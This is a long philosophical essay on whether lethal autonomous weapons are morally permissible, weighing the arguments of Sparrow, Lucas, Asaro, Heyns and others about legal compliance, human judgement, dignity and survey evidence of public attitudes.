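### Ethics is not a list of rules

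Sparrow thinks the governor depends on an impoverished picture of ethics as a set of clear rules, with a clear order of priority when they conflict. He argues that philosophers' theories are only sketches of intuitions that vary greatly with context, and that applying even these sketches takes judgement. A program that weighed consequences, for example, would have to decide how far into the future to look. He also holds that ethics is about what actions mean. Deliberately killing a person is usually murder, but it may be an act of war or self-defence, and telling these apart requires understanding intention, legitimacy and justice. He adds that even a complete list of these distinctions would not explain why murder is a great evil.

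Lucas can accept most of this, because his argument does not require the machine to reason about ethics. If the vehicle does not attack a ferry, the ferry is equally safe whether or not the software understands why it should be spared. Sparrow suspects that the idea of an ethical machine comes from behaviourism, which explains minds entirely in terms of behaviour, but one can judge legal compliance by behaviour without accepting behaviourism.

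But the law also depends on judgement, because it forbids "excessive" harm and requires "feasible" precautions. Sparrow points out that the number of civilian deaths an attacker may knowingly cause depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to attack it and whether the chance will come again. In 2016 he found it difficult to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level intelligence. Lucas was less pessimistic, and in their joint paper he describes the potential to judge proportionality better than people do as an important part of these weapons' promise. Software has since become much better at reasoning in ordinary language, so predictions that it will never make such judgements well look less secure. However, judging a battle from a sonar trace is harder than answering questions about one.

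A better answer is that an officer can do the weighing in advance. Sparrow allows that when fighting is confined to a distinct area, especially underwater, and victory there matters enough, destroying any military object present might be justified. The machine would then only have to recognise the objects. But the officer's judgement can go out of date. If the enemy agrees on the fourth day to surrender, a vehicle out of contact until the sixth will still be acting on the assessment made before it sailed.

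### Two civilians or three

Sparrow also objects to the standard itself. Nobody would excuse a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants because others in similar circumstances kill three. We owe it to the innocent not to kill them wrongly at all, and we can reasonably expect this of people even though they seldom achieve it. According to Sparrow, fielding a machine that we expect to break the rules makes sense only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. Sparrow acknowledges in a note that Lucas had set out the same objection in 2011, so Lucas knew of it when he adopted the human standard.

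The obvious reply is that every weapon carries some risk of error. Any navy that fights knows that some of its torpedoes will go astray and its crews will misidentify some ships. Anderson and Waxman (2017) quote the Pentagon's 2012 directive as aiming to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", not to eliminate them. No weapon or crew can meet a standard of perfection that rules out ever killing a civilian by mistake. But a well-tested machine could meet one that rules out only deliberate or negligent killing of civilians, because its remaining errors would be accidents.

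Sparrow could respond that a misidentification is a different kind of accident from a mechanical failure. A failed gyroscope can turn a torpedo towards a ferry without anyone having judged the ferry to be a target, whereas a lookout who carelessly reports the ferry as a destroyer has misjudged it. Software that matches the ferry's sound to a destroyer does the lookout's job but, like a gyroscope, cannot be careless. Lucas treats the software's mistakes as product defects for which the maker pays compensation, while Sparrow treats them as failures of distinction that the commander knew would occur.

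A commander who sends out human crews also knows that some of them will break the rules, and few people think this makes every deployment wrong. The usual explanation is that each sailor could have obeyed and is to blame for not doing so. With a machine, there is no such person between the commander and the error, which is a reason to demand more of the commander before launch, but not to demand perfection. The soldier's excuse fails because he could have avoided killing any civilians. A commander choosing between a crew that will probably kill three and a machine that will probably kill two doesn't have that option, unless the attack can be called off.

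A comparison of error rates leaves out how often the navy attacks. If crews make 100 attacks with an error rate of three per cent, they attack three wrong targets. If machines are cheap and safe enough for the navy to make 200 attacks, an error rate of two per cent produces four. Arkin reasons that a robot which obeys the law better than people will save civilian lives, but this follows only if the navy does not use it to fight more. Passing the human standard is therefore necessary, as Lucas maintains, but it doesn't show that a particular attack is justified.

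### Would civilians choose the machine?

Some defenders of uncrewed weapons appeal to what civilians want. Brian Williams argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. One could make the same argument for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer bystanders, and it would seem to rest on the civilians' own preferences as well as on the number of deaths.

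Sparrow replies that this consent is coerced. The attacker has in effect told the civilians that it will risk their lives either with machines or with poorly trained, heavily armed nineteen-year-olds. The civilians may have done nothing to bring about the war, and some may have voted against the government that did. Preferring the machines is rational, but it doesn't give the attacker permission to use them. Sparrow concludes that any force the argument has comes from the lower number of deaths.

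People can give valid consent when all their options are bad, as when a patient agrees to an amputation. But the surgeon did not cause the gangrene, whereas the attacker creates the danger to the civilians. This problem largely remains even if the attacker is fighting a just war. If its attacks are permissible anyway, it doesn't need the civilians' consent, and if they are not, the civilians' choice between two wrongful threats cannot make them permissible.

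But Sparrow concludes too quickly that only the number of deaths is left. Suppose a navy will justifiably attack enemy warships in a strait, using either crews or machines. If the machines would lower the risk to every ferry passenger and merchant sailor, each of these people could complain about being exposed to the greater risk from crews. That complaint is about how the navy treats that person, and it doesn't depend on adding up deaths or on anyone's consent.

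This argument depends on the machines being safer for everyone. Software may fail in different cases from people. A classifier could be better than any crew at recognising large ferries but worse with old fishing boats, whose engines are badly worn and appear in few recordings. The average risk would fall while the risk to fishermen rose, and they would have a complaint that the average conceals. A navy relying on this argument would need benchmarks for each kind of vessel it might meet, which is a stricter requirement than any in Lucas's precepts.

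## Asaro: a duty not to hand the decision to a machine

Lucas would let a navy use an autonomous weapon once tests show that it obeys the law at least as reliably as a crew. Asaro thinks no test result could justify this. He argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority or capability to start using lethal force unless a human has judged that force morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". If he is right, the navy wronged the destroyer's crew by leaving the attack to the vehicle, even though the ship was a lawful target and the software identified it correctly.

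He starts from human rights, which he takes to have moral standing whether or not any law recognises them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has rights to life and due process, in war as in peace, and others may override them only under limited conditions.
2. Meeting those conditions takes a judgement that killing is legitimate in the case at hand.
3. An automated process cannot make that judgement.
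4. Someone who has to make it may pass the task only to another responsible human being, and must then oversee that person.
5. So nobody may let a machine start lethal force without a human judgement on that use of it.

The duty applies to individuals and states in peacetime as well as armed forces at war. Since it covers giving a machine the capability to decide to kill, a navy might breach it just by installing the software, before any vehicle fires. Asaro adds that similar arguments might apply to automated arrests, evictions and refusals of healthcare. He bases his case for requiring a human judgement each time partly on the rules of war and partly on a comparison with courts.

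### Do the rules of war presuppose human judgement?

Asaro argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity, the rule that force must serve a legitimate military purpose, implicitly require human judgement. His main example is the civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting and so loses protection from attack. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets three conditions for direct participation. The civilian's act must be likely to cause serious enough harm, such as damage to one side's military operations. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to do so in support of one side and against the other.

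Suppose a fishing boat radios a warship's position, and enemy aircraft attack the warship soon afterwards. The skipper probably took part in the fighting if he was guiding the aircraft, but he did not if he was warning other boats to keep clear, even though the message might be the same. Asaro points out that the Red Cross calls its conditions for counting someone as taking part in the fighting "guidelines" because they help a moral agent to interpret a situation.

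Asaro makes a similar point about proportionality. An attacker cannot look up how much a military objective is worth or how much weight to give the lives at risk, and people partly set these values as they judge. He concludes that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives an attack may take. A machine that considers nothing cannot fulfil this duty, even if it attacks the same targets a careful officer would have.

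The fishing boat shows that distinction sometimes takes judgement of this kind, but not that every attack does. A destroyer in the open ocean raises none of these difficulties. The rules also unsurprisingly address human beings, since there was no other kind of combatant when they were written. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This fits Asaro's view that a person must decide, but it also fits Lucas's, because the officer who plans a patrol and approves its targets is arguably planning an attack.

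Anderson and Waxman objected that the moral case against autonomous weapons ultimately rests on a principle that people either accept or reject. Asaro replied that the law already contains the principle. If the law is compatible with both his view and theirs, he still needs a moral argument for his own.

### Due process for combatants

Asaro sees due process as essentially the right to question a rule and how it applies to one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. He accepts that judges and juries make mistakes, but he would still reject a program that made fewer, because he thinks human judgement is part of what makes a proceeding just. For example, even if software predicted a jury's verdict with perfect accuracy, the defendant would not have had a trial.

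Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013, when he was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) agrees with Asaro about courts. He thinks people would not accept justice from a computer even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's. But he concedes that decisions in war are different because they respond to an emergency.

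A murder trial is about what the accused did, and he can dispute it. A cook asleep aboard a destroyer may have done nothing he could be accused of, but the law lets the enemy kill him because he belongs to the opposing armed forces. As Heyns notes, commanders may target categories of people by status, without identifying individuals who pose an immediate threat. No captain hears the cook's side before firing. If due process means a chance to question the rules and appeal, the cook doesn't get it whether a crewed submarine or an autonomous vehicle attacks him.

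A right against arbitrary killing suits combatants better, because even someone the enemy may lawfully kill can object to being killed arbitrarily. Drawing on Asaro, Heyns argues that killing by a fully autonomous machine is always arbitrary, because nobody has the authority to use lethal force without applying their mind, and people cannot delegate authority they lack.

Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, replies that a process that reliably complies with the law of war must be sensitive to the concerns behind that law, so calling the process arbitrary is a contradiction. He argues that the complaint is really a doubt about whether the machine will comply.

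Zając and Heyns use "arbitrary" in different senses. Zając means a decision that ignores the relevant reasons, whereas Heyns means one that nobody with the proper authority has made. If a court clerk learned to reason exactly like the judge and sentenced prisoners in her absence, the sentences would not be arbitrary in Zając's sense, but the prisoners could still fairly complain. So Zając has not refuted the argument. However, the prisoners can complain because they already have a right to a judge's decision, and Asaro and Heyns need to show that an enemy sailor has a comparable right.

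The UN Human Rights Committee has left this open. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) reports that the committee's 2019 comment on the right to life lists a lack of due process among the things that can make a killing arbitrary. But the committee recommended only that states not put autonomous weapons into operation until someone shows that their use conforms with the right to life. If Asaro is right, nobody could show this for a weapon that attacks without a human judgement.

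A navy might owe an enemy sailor a basic check before it fires, rather than a hearing. Zając points out that combatants keep some rights in battle. Their enemies may not kill them after they surrender, or when their deaths would clearly advance no military goal. One could reasonably hold that somebody should check for both conditions shortly before firing, which the officer who launched the vehicle six days earlier could not do.

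### Who decided to sink the destroyer?

Asaro says that each person in the military chain of command bears responsibility for the force used. A commander can delegate the obligation to judge to a subordinate, but must then oversee them. A machine cannot take on this obligation because it is not a responsible agent.

Lucas could agree with Asaro that the machine is not a responsible agent but conclude that the officer who launches it delegates no decision. A torpedo isn't a responsible agent either, and nobody thinks that a captain delegates a decision to a torpedo. If the vehicle makes no decisions, the only decision is the officer's decision to launch it.

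Asaro's best reply is that the officer left some questions open at launch and nobody answered them afterwards. The software determined whether the sound came from an enemy destroyer, but neither it nor any person judged whether sinking the ship was still justified. The wrong would then be that nobody made this judgement, and its seriousness would depend on how much the officer had left open.

Heyns is close to this position. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, though not necessarily for every release of force. If an operator confines a weapon to an area without civilians, Heyns counts that as a human decision about distinction. But he also wants the decision to be close to the attack in time and place. In his example of a potentially acceptable use, a machine enters a building soon after its release to attack one commander whom a person has identified.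 A six-day patrol across open sea would be much harder to justify by this standard. Asaro is stricter because he demands a considered human decision in every use of force, which seems to exclude treating a whole patrol as a single use.

### The gunner and the radar contact

Suppose a gunner on a frigate sees an unidentified contact on the radar, closing fast and not answering radio calls. He has forty seconds to decide, and he fires. His decision is specific and conscious, but he knows nothing about the people aboard, if there are any, and has hardly had time to think about them.

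Asaro says that including a human in the process is not enough. That person needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. Someone who just presses a button to approve targets from a list may be "no better than an automaton". The gunner's decision probably does not meet these criteria. Asaro would hold him less responsible because of the pressure, but warns against basing our standard for lethal decisions on the allowances we make for people under pressure. He considers it irresponsible to design systems that make such pressure more likely.

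This is consistent, but it affects much more than robots. Warships often fight at long range, sometimes in a hurry, against contacts their crews never see, so much ordinary naval combat would fail the test. Asaro could lower the standard until the gunner passes. But if forty seconds' thought about a symbol on a screen is enough, an officer who spent two days studying the patrol area seems to have given the destroyer's crew at least as much consideration. The gunner still has the advantage of having judged this particular contact, on current information.

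### Mines

An officer who lays a minefield does not judge each ship that enters it, so the duty appears to condemn sea mines, including CAPTOR. Asaro might accept this, since he cites the international ban on landmines as evidence that prohibitions can work. But that ban covers only mines designed to be set off by people. Navies may still lawfully lay mines against ships, so he would be asking them to give up an established weapon.

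He could instead exempt contact mines because they decide nothing, but the duty as he words it covers any "machine or automated process", which seems to include a contact fuse. The exemption would also, oddly, let a navy lay mines that sink whatever touches them but not mines that first check whether the ship is a warship. A minelayer might claim to have made the judgement in advance, by choosing the location and warning merchant ships, but Lucas could say much the same about the officer who launches the vehicle.

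Asaro allows that negotiators could exempt missile defences from a treaty. But if the duty not to hand the decision to a machine follows from the right to life, negotiators cannot release anyone from it. A better justification for letting Phalanx fire at an incoming missile is that nobody is aboard the missile.

### Machines as advisers

Arkin had argued that machines would avoid the errors people make out of fear and stress. Asaro replies that remote control can remove much of that stress without automating the decision to kill. And if software could distinguish civilians from combatants better than any human, armed forces could use it to advise the person who decides. He wants research money to go into improving human decisions, and expects a ban to steer engineers towards that work.

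This is a good answer wherever there is a communications link. Aboard the *Vincennes*, software that flagged the crew's error might have saved the airliner. But if people wrongly overrule the software more often than they catch its mistakes, keeping them in charge will lead to more deaths. Asaro would have to accept those deaths, and he does insist that no end is desirable enough to justify every means.

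An underwater vehicle may have nobody to advise. A navy that accepted the duty would have to keep crews in its submarines, make its vehicles signal for permission at the risk of discovery, or forgo some lawful attacks. Each could endanger its own sailors, whom Lucas thinks the navy has a duty to protect.

### Today's machines or any machine?

Some of Asaro's reasons for thinking that machines cannot judge concern technology. He describes systems that people must program in advance and that can learn very little. He contrasts chess, which has exact rules, with the law of war, which requires interpretation. He writes that no known system can draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives, as a judge must, and that it may be impossible to build one. These reasons are dated, because programs can now learn from examples and discuss both sides of a legal dispute, unlike the fixed sets of rules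 he mostly had in mind. But discussing a dispute well is not evidence that they could judge proportionality in battle.

Another of Asaro's reasons would hold however far the technology advanced. He says that when the state determines a person's rights, we should not accept an automated system in place of a human official, no matter how well it performs. On this view, a machine is by definition unable to make the judgement, just as it is unable to return a jury's verdict, because both have to come from a human being. The argument works only if killing in war requires a judgement of that kind, and Lucas denies that it does.

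Human Rights Watch made both kinds of argument in 2025. In discussing policing, it said that a machine could probably never interpret information about people as well as a person does. It added that even if one could, other problems would remain, including violations of human dignity.

### The argument from dignity

Heyns thinks even a lawful target keeps a right to dignity, which entitles each person to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. He says an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed and removes any hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He also argues that force in war must be legal and that a human must judge it warranted in the particular case. With an autonomous weapon, no human makes that judgment.

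Asaro compares such weapons to a mandatory death penalty, which many regard as a violation of the right to life. The legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider the individual case. An attack that follows week-old instructions is troubling for the same reason. But the prisoner is already in custody and could be given another sentence, whereas a submarine captain can seldom capture an enemy destroyer. Navies also decide in advance when they order human crews to sink enemy warships on sight, although a captain may notice something that the orders did not cover.

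Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling by the German Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of those on board. The ruling is weaker support than it seems, because a human minister would have made that decision, so the violation did not depend on the absence of human judgement.

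Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons kill without understanding the value of life and reduce people to data points, using proxies such as weight, heat or sound. This description fits war at sea poorly, because the vehicle's library records the sounds of ships and contains no data about their crews. The captain of a crewed submarine may work from much the same sounds, but unlike the software, he knows that there are people aboard. Whether his knowing this gives the crew anything they are owed depends on what respect requires. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to address that question.

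### Objections to the argument from dignity

Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes human dignity as an "essentially open concept", which lets even fierce adversaries voice agreement. That is useful in diplomacy but unhelpful in an argument about a particular weapon. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports that Birnbacher objects to "inflationary" uses of the term, such as applying it to the whole human species or equating it with all of morality. Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, adds that people use "dignity" both for a worth that nobody can lose and for a standing that humiliation can reduce. Heyns could say that an attack may fail to respect a worth it cannot remove, but he would then have to explain what respecting that worth involves in combat.

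The argument may also condemn ordinary weapons. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, set out a dilemma in a 2018 post on an ICRC blog. If dignity is a value that comes from our ability to make our own choices, any weapon that kills us destroys that ability, so a rifle is as bad as a robot. If dignity is instead a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might violate it, but so might being killed by a virus, a conclusion she finds counter-intuitive. A critic of autonomous weapons could answer that nobody sends the virus. On this view, the wrong is committed by people who send something of lower rank to kill, but that would also apply to people who fire torpedoes.

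*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* says that opponents would need to find a property that all and only these weapons have and that is always inconsistent with dignity. The obvious candidate is that no human judges the attack. This separates the vehicle from a crewed submarine, but it is also true of a contact mine, and whether it always violates dignity is the point in dispute. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that precise weapons might reduce violations of dignity by killing people at once, which spares them a long and degrading death. This argument is weak at sea, where sailors may burn or drown slowly whether a person or a machine fired the torpedo.

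Whose dignity is at stake is also unclear. According to Zając, Birnbacher considers only civilians, because soldiers are active players in war and must therefore accept being passive ones. On that view, the destroyer's crew would have no complaint. Zając rightly objects that soldiers can still be wronged by how an enemy kills them, for example by treachery. Sharkey reports that Birnbacher does accept that civilians' dread of autonomous weapons could be severe enough to violate their dignity. Merchant sailors might well feel such dread in waters where armed vehicles patrol, but mines and missiles could cause it too.

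Heyns extends the concern to the people in whose name the machine kills, because they lose the chance to make a moral choice and answer for it. This would give citizens a reason to object to their own navy's weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons wrong the enemy.

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist, raises a practical difficulty in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*. He expects armed forces to prefer craft that can switch between remote and autonomous control, so outsiders often could not tell whether a particular killing had violated anyone's dignity. Survivors of a torpedo attack often could not tell either. Baker admits that an undetected violation is still a violation, as when a voyeur is never caught, but he thinks such violations are an uncomfortable basis for regulating war. Asaro's duty avoids part of this problem because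 it also forbids giving a machine the capability to decide to kill. Inspectors might find that capability in the software even if nobody could prove that the navy had used it.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and that opponents would be wiser to use several kinds of objection. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, would put dignity first. They warn that if campaigners object only that the machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, they will have no objection left once engineers solve that problem. Their warning is a good reason to look for an objection that doesn't depend on the state of technology, but it doesn't show whether Heyns has found one.

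## Sparrow: whether killing by machine disrespects the enemy

Sparrow wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if they made no mistakes, because he had conceded that they might identify warships, tanks and aircraft in a limited area more reliably than people do. He based his objection on what attackers owe their enemies, and he took his account of those obligations from an essay Thomas Nagel wrote during the Vietnam War.

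### Nagel: hostility must fit its target

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) defends a qualified version of absolutism, a strict form of deontology. Such an absolutist may kill in war, but he thinks that no amount of good can justify certain acts, such as murdering prisoners. Nagel admits that in an extreme enough case a person may have to do something terrible, but he denies that this makes it all right.

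Nagel bases his explanation of why absolutists permit some killing and forbid the rest on the idea that war is a relation between persons. He argues that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. Whatever we intentionally do to someone "must be aimed at him as a subject", he writes, and the victim should be able to recognise the attitude behind it and see that it is directed at him.

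Nagel gives the example of a quarrel with a taxi driver about the fare, in which it is out of place to mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres because neither has anything to do with the quarrel. Shooting a soldier who is throwing grenades at you satisfies the principle, since you are responding to the threat he poses. Shooting his wife and children to distract him violates it, even if it would let you capture him. Nagel tentatively connects this with whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. An attacker can say "It's either you or me" to an enemy soldier, but could not tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

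The principle also limits how an attacker may treat a lawful target. Nagel condemns napalm, flamethrowers and expanding bullets because they do far more than stop a soldier from fighting, and so attack "the men, not the soldiers". He says that hostility that isn't based on anything about the victim comes to resemble a purely bureaucratic operation. That phrase could easily describe the sinking of the destroyer, in which software matched a sound to one in its library and launched a torpedo.

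But the principle doesn't require the attacker to see the victim, or to decide at the moment of the attack. In a note, Nagel considers whether modern war is too impersonal and too large to satisfy his principle, in which case absolutists would have to become pacifists. He doesn't pursue the idea, and he doubts that a technology determines how it is used. The possibility is awkward for anyone who applies the principle to autonomous weapons, because a principle that condemned all impersonal killing would not single out those weapons.

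### Is the robot the killer or the tool?

Sparrow draws on Nagel to interpret the rules of war. An attacker who asks whether someone is a civilian grants that this person might have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges the person's humanity. On this reading, distinction and proportionality require the attacker to stand in a relationship to the people attacked and any bystanders who may die with them.

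When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, that relationship seems to be missing. The machine cannot acknowledge anyone, and Sparrow says that no one decides whether the target should live or die. He thinks this is what troubles most people about "killer robots".

He then raises a difficulty for his own argument. It treats the robot as though it did the killing, which is strange because the robot is not a moral agent. We could equally well regard the robot as a tool with which one person tries to kill another. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who authorised the launch and the people she intended to kill.

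The officer who launches the vehicle does not know whom it will kill. That may not even be settled at launch, because it depends on which ship comes within range. But Sparrow points out that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is also unlikely to know whom she will kill, and that someone who lays a mine leaves open who will set it off. If respect for the enemy is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it would be impossible for the officer who launches the vehicle.

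This leaves Sparrow with a dilemma. If the robot is the killer, the objection is powerful, but it depends on treating a machine as an agent when it probably isn't one. If the robot is a tool, the objection doesn't depend on that, but it seems to apply equally to weapons that armed forces have used for generations.

A machine might also fall short of moral agency and still make enough of its own choices to interrupt the link between the officer's intention and the deaths. Sparrow remarks that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely carries out somebody's intention. This point is close to his earlier argument about the responsibility gap, but he suspects that it needs a richer notion of autonomy than the one he is using. He also concedes that some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency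 at all. The vehicle that sank the destroyer seems to have had none, since it only compared sounds.

Someone could also accept the comparison with older weapons and think worse of those weapons as a result. As Sparrow says, people often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, especially by mines. He doesn't pursue this objection because the ethics of war has not yet rejected every weapon of this sort. A navy that rejected them all would have to give up its mines and long-range missiles, and perhaps any torpedo its crews fire at a sonar contact.

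### The argument from convention

Sparrow avoids this problem by accepting that the officer does the killing and stands in a relationship to her victims, but arguing that the relationship is one of disrespect. Whether treatment is respectful depends partly on what people take it to mean. Nagel had allowed for this in a note about why it seems appropriate to punch someone who has insulted you. He answered that in our culture a punch is an insult as well as an injury.

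Sparrow uses the example of the dead. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's corpse cause him no suffering, but people widely regard this as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation, and their views may change. The duty to treat the dead with respect is deeper and much less open to revision. Sparrow thinks that killing by robot has the same structure:

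1. Attackers must respect the humanity even of enemies they may kill.
2. Shared social understandings partly settle which treatment is respectful.
3. Most people feel strongly that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for the value of a human life.
4. So an officer who sends one treats the enemy disrespectfully, even if the target is lawful and the robot never errs.

Sparrow wrote more bluntly in his manuscript that to make people liable to be killed by robots is to treat them "like vermin", but he left that sentence out of the main text of the published article.

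Sparrow can use this argument to answer those who say that a missile kills in the same way whether a helicopter pilot, a remote operator or a robot fires it. If the robot counts as the officer's means of killing when we look for a relationship between her and the victims, it must also count as her means when we judge how she killed them. She killed them by sending a robot, not by firing a missile. Similarly, a torpedo does the same damage to the destroyer whether it comes from a crewed submarine or an uncrewed vehicle, but this doesn't show that sending the vehicle expresses the same attitude as sending the submarine.

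The comparison with vermin is less convincing. People put down rat poison because they don't think rats deserve any consideration. A navy may send an uncrewed vehicle because it wants to keep its own sailors alive, which implies nothing about the worth of enemy sailors. Sparrow could answer that an act can have a public meaning whatever its motive, just as a remark can be insulting even when the speaker means no harm. But motives matter even in the treatment of the dead. Few people would say that soldiers who burn enemy bodies to prevent an epidemic have mutilated them.

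It is also unclear whether autonomy is what people find degrading. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, reports a 2024 warning by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that remote platforms can dehumanise their targets and reduce them to data points. If this is right, the complaint also applies to weapons that a human operates remotely.

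### What the surveys measured

Whether most people regard killing by robot as disrespectful is an empirical question. Sparrow relies on a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, which she described in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. Through the polling company YouGov, she asked 1,000 Americans about robotic weapons that choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. YouGov matched the respondents on characteristics such as age, income, party and military status. Fifty-five per cent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent strongly. Ten per cent were strongly in favour, 16 per cent somewhat in favour and 18 per cent unsure. In answer to a second question, 53 per cent supported the new campaign for a ban.

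These figures show considerable opposition, but a narrow majority is a weak basis for a convention. If 26 per cent of Americans told a pollster that they approved of mutilating corpses, we would doubt there was a settled understanding against it. People can also oppose autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to respect. They may reject all war, dislike the advantage that rich countries would gain, or expect the machines to make mistakes.

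A 28-country survey that Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 is more useful because it asked opponents for their reasons. About 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, and 66 per cent of those opponents, or roughly 40 per cent of all respondents, said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is the best evidence for Sparrow's premise among these surveys, but the respondents who gave this reason were still a minority, and a person could hold this view without having the victim's dignity in mind.

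Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, ran experiments to find out how political framing would affect the opposition that Carpenter had found. Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops.

Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had not mentioned unwanted side effects or moral concerns, and so had primed people to think only about usefulness. In her view, he measured when people will depart from their moral starting point because an expert has invited them to. Horowitz replied in his own Duck of Minerva post (2016) that they agreed about a good deal, including what his research showed, but disagreed about some questions of survey method. Carpenter has a point, because a person can find a way of killing disrespectful and still accept it to save their own country's soldiers.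 But this defence creates a problem for Sparrow. If people readily accept autonomous weapons when these protect troops, they are treating any disrespect they see as one consideration to weigh against others.

Competition between states has a similar effect. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey by West in which 30 per cent supported developing artificial intelligence for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. That question covered much more than weapons that choose their own targets. *AI on the Battlefield*, which surveyed 2,500 people in the United States about lethal autonomous weapons, found that support rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them.

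Millar and Moon warn in *How to Engage the Public* (2015) that questions can bias answers by stirring up moral emotions or by describing robots in human terms. The second kind of bias is a particular problem for Sparrow. A person who reads about robots that "make decisions" to kill probably imagines the robot as the killer, with nobody behind it. Sparrow thinks this picture is wrong when the machine lacks agency, but also that it is central to the public's concern. If people are revolted because they misunderstand who does the killing, their revulsion probably can't determine what the killing expresses. Sparrow could reply that many customs began in error and still deserve respect, as burial customs do among people who no longer share the beliefs behind them. But burial customs have outlasted those beliefs, and nobody yet knows whether this revulsion would outlast the misunderstanding.

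Later research tries to separate the reasons people oppose autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a survey experiment from 2023, examined three: the technology is prone to accidents, responsibility is hard to assign when something goes wrong, and automated killing is inherently undignified. Only the last bears directly on Sparrow's premise. In 2026, Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarised an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

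The result about the enemy's identity could give Sparrow's view some support. If people objected to robots only because they thought this particular enemy deserved better, one might expect them to object less when the target is a terrorist group. But the same result would appear if most people were worried about errors and did not consider the enemy's dignity.

Sparrow leaves open whose understanding of these weapons counts when countries differ. Nagel's requirement that the victim be able to recognise the attitude behind the attack suggests that the victims' understanding counts. If so, an officer might wrong the enemy by using a weapon that her own society accepts but theirs finds degrading, just as she might by ignoring their burial customs. She might wrong nobody by using a weapon that her own society finds degrading if the enemy's society considers it ordinary. A survey of the attacking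 country's public would then be the wrong evidence, as Carpenter's survey of Americans would be for an American navy.

### No difference from accepted weapons

Much of the reply that Jenkins and Purves (2016) make in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* is already in Sparrow's dilemma. They argue that his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it cannot support a moral difference. In their view, if killing people with a cruise missile shows them enough respect, so does killing them with an autonomous weapon.

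This is persuasive against the claim that the officer has no relationship with her victims, which Sparrow had more or less given up. It doesn't refute the argument from convention, because a convention can create a difference where there was none. A raised middle finger is ruder than a raised thumb only because people take it to be. Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion counts against adopting a technology. But they add that many influences can sway public opinion, only some of them related to what is right, and that ethicists shouldn't let it decide the matter when no robust moral distinction supports it.

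They are right that some conventions deserve no weight. If an enemy's sailors thought it degrading to die in an attack by a ship under a woman's command, that would give her navy no good reason to relieve her. But a custom can matter even to those who see no point in it. A crew that recovers an enemy's body and throws it overboard with the rubbish shows disrespect, though a few words and a flag would do the dead man no good. One relevant difference is that giving in to the prejudice would insult the captain, whereas a burial ceremony insults nobody. Refraining from sending robots insults nobody either, so if people do regard killing by robot as degrading, the navy has a reason not to do it.

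But that reason may be weak. Kantian philosophers base the most serious moral duties, such as the duties not to murder or torture, on respect for persons. Observing people's customs also shows them respect, but more symbolically, and other concerns can override it more easily. A captain may skip the burial if stopping would expose his ship to attack, but he may not shoot survivors in the water to avoid the same danger. If sending a robot is like skipping the burial, a navy could justify it as a way to protect its sailors' lives.

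Sparrow's comparison with corpses doesn't show that sending a robot to kill is any worse than a British deception that used a dead man's body. In 1943 a submarine released the body off the coast of Spain, dressed as an officer and carrying false papers, to mislead Germany about the coming invasion of Sicily. The man had never agreed to this. Few people condemn the operation today, presumably because they think it saved many lives. So even the deep respect that Sparrow says we owe the dead can be outweighed by the needs of the living. He would need a further reason to think that the respect at stake in killing by robot can't be outweighed in the same way.

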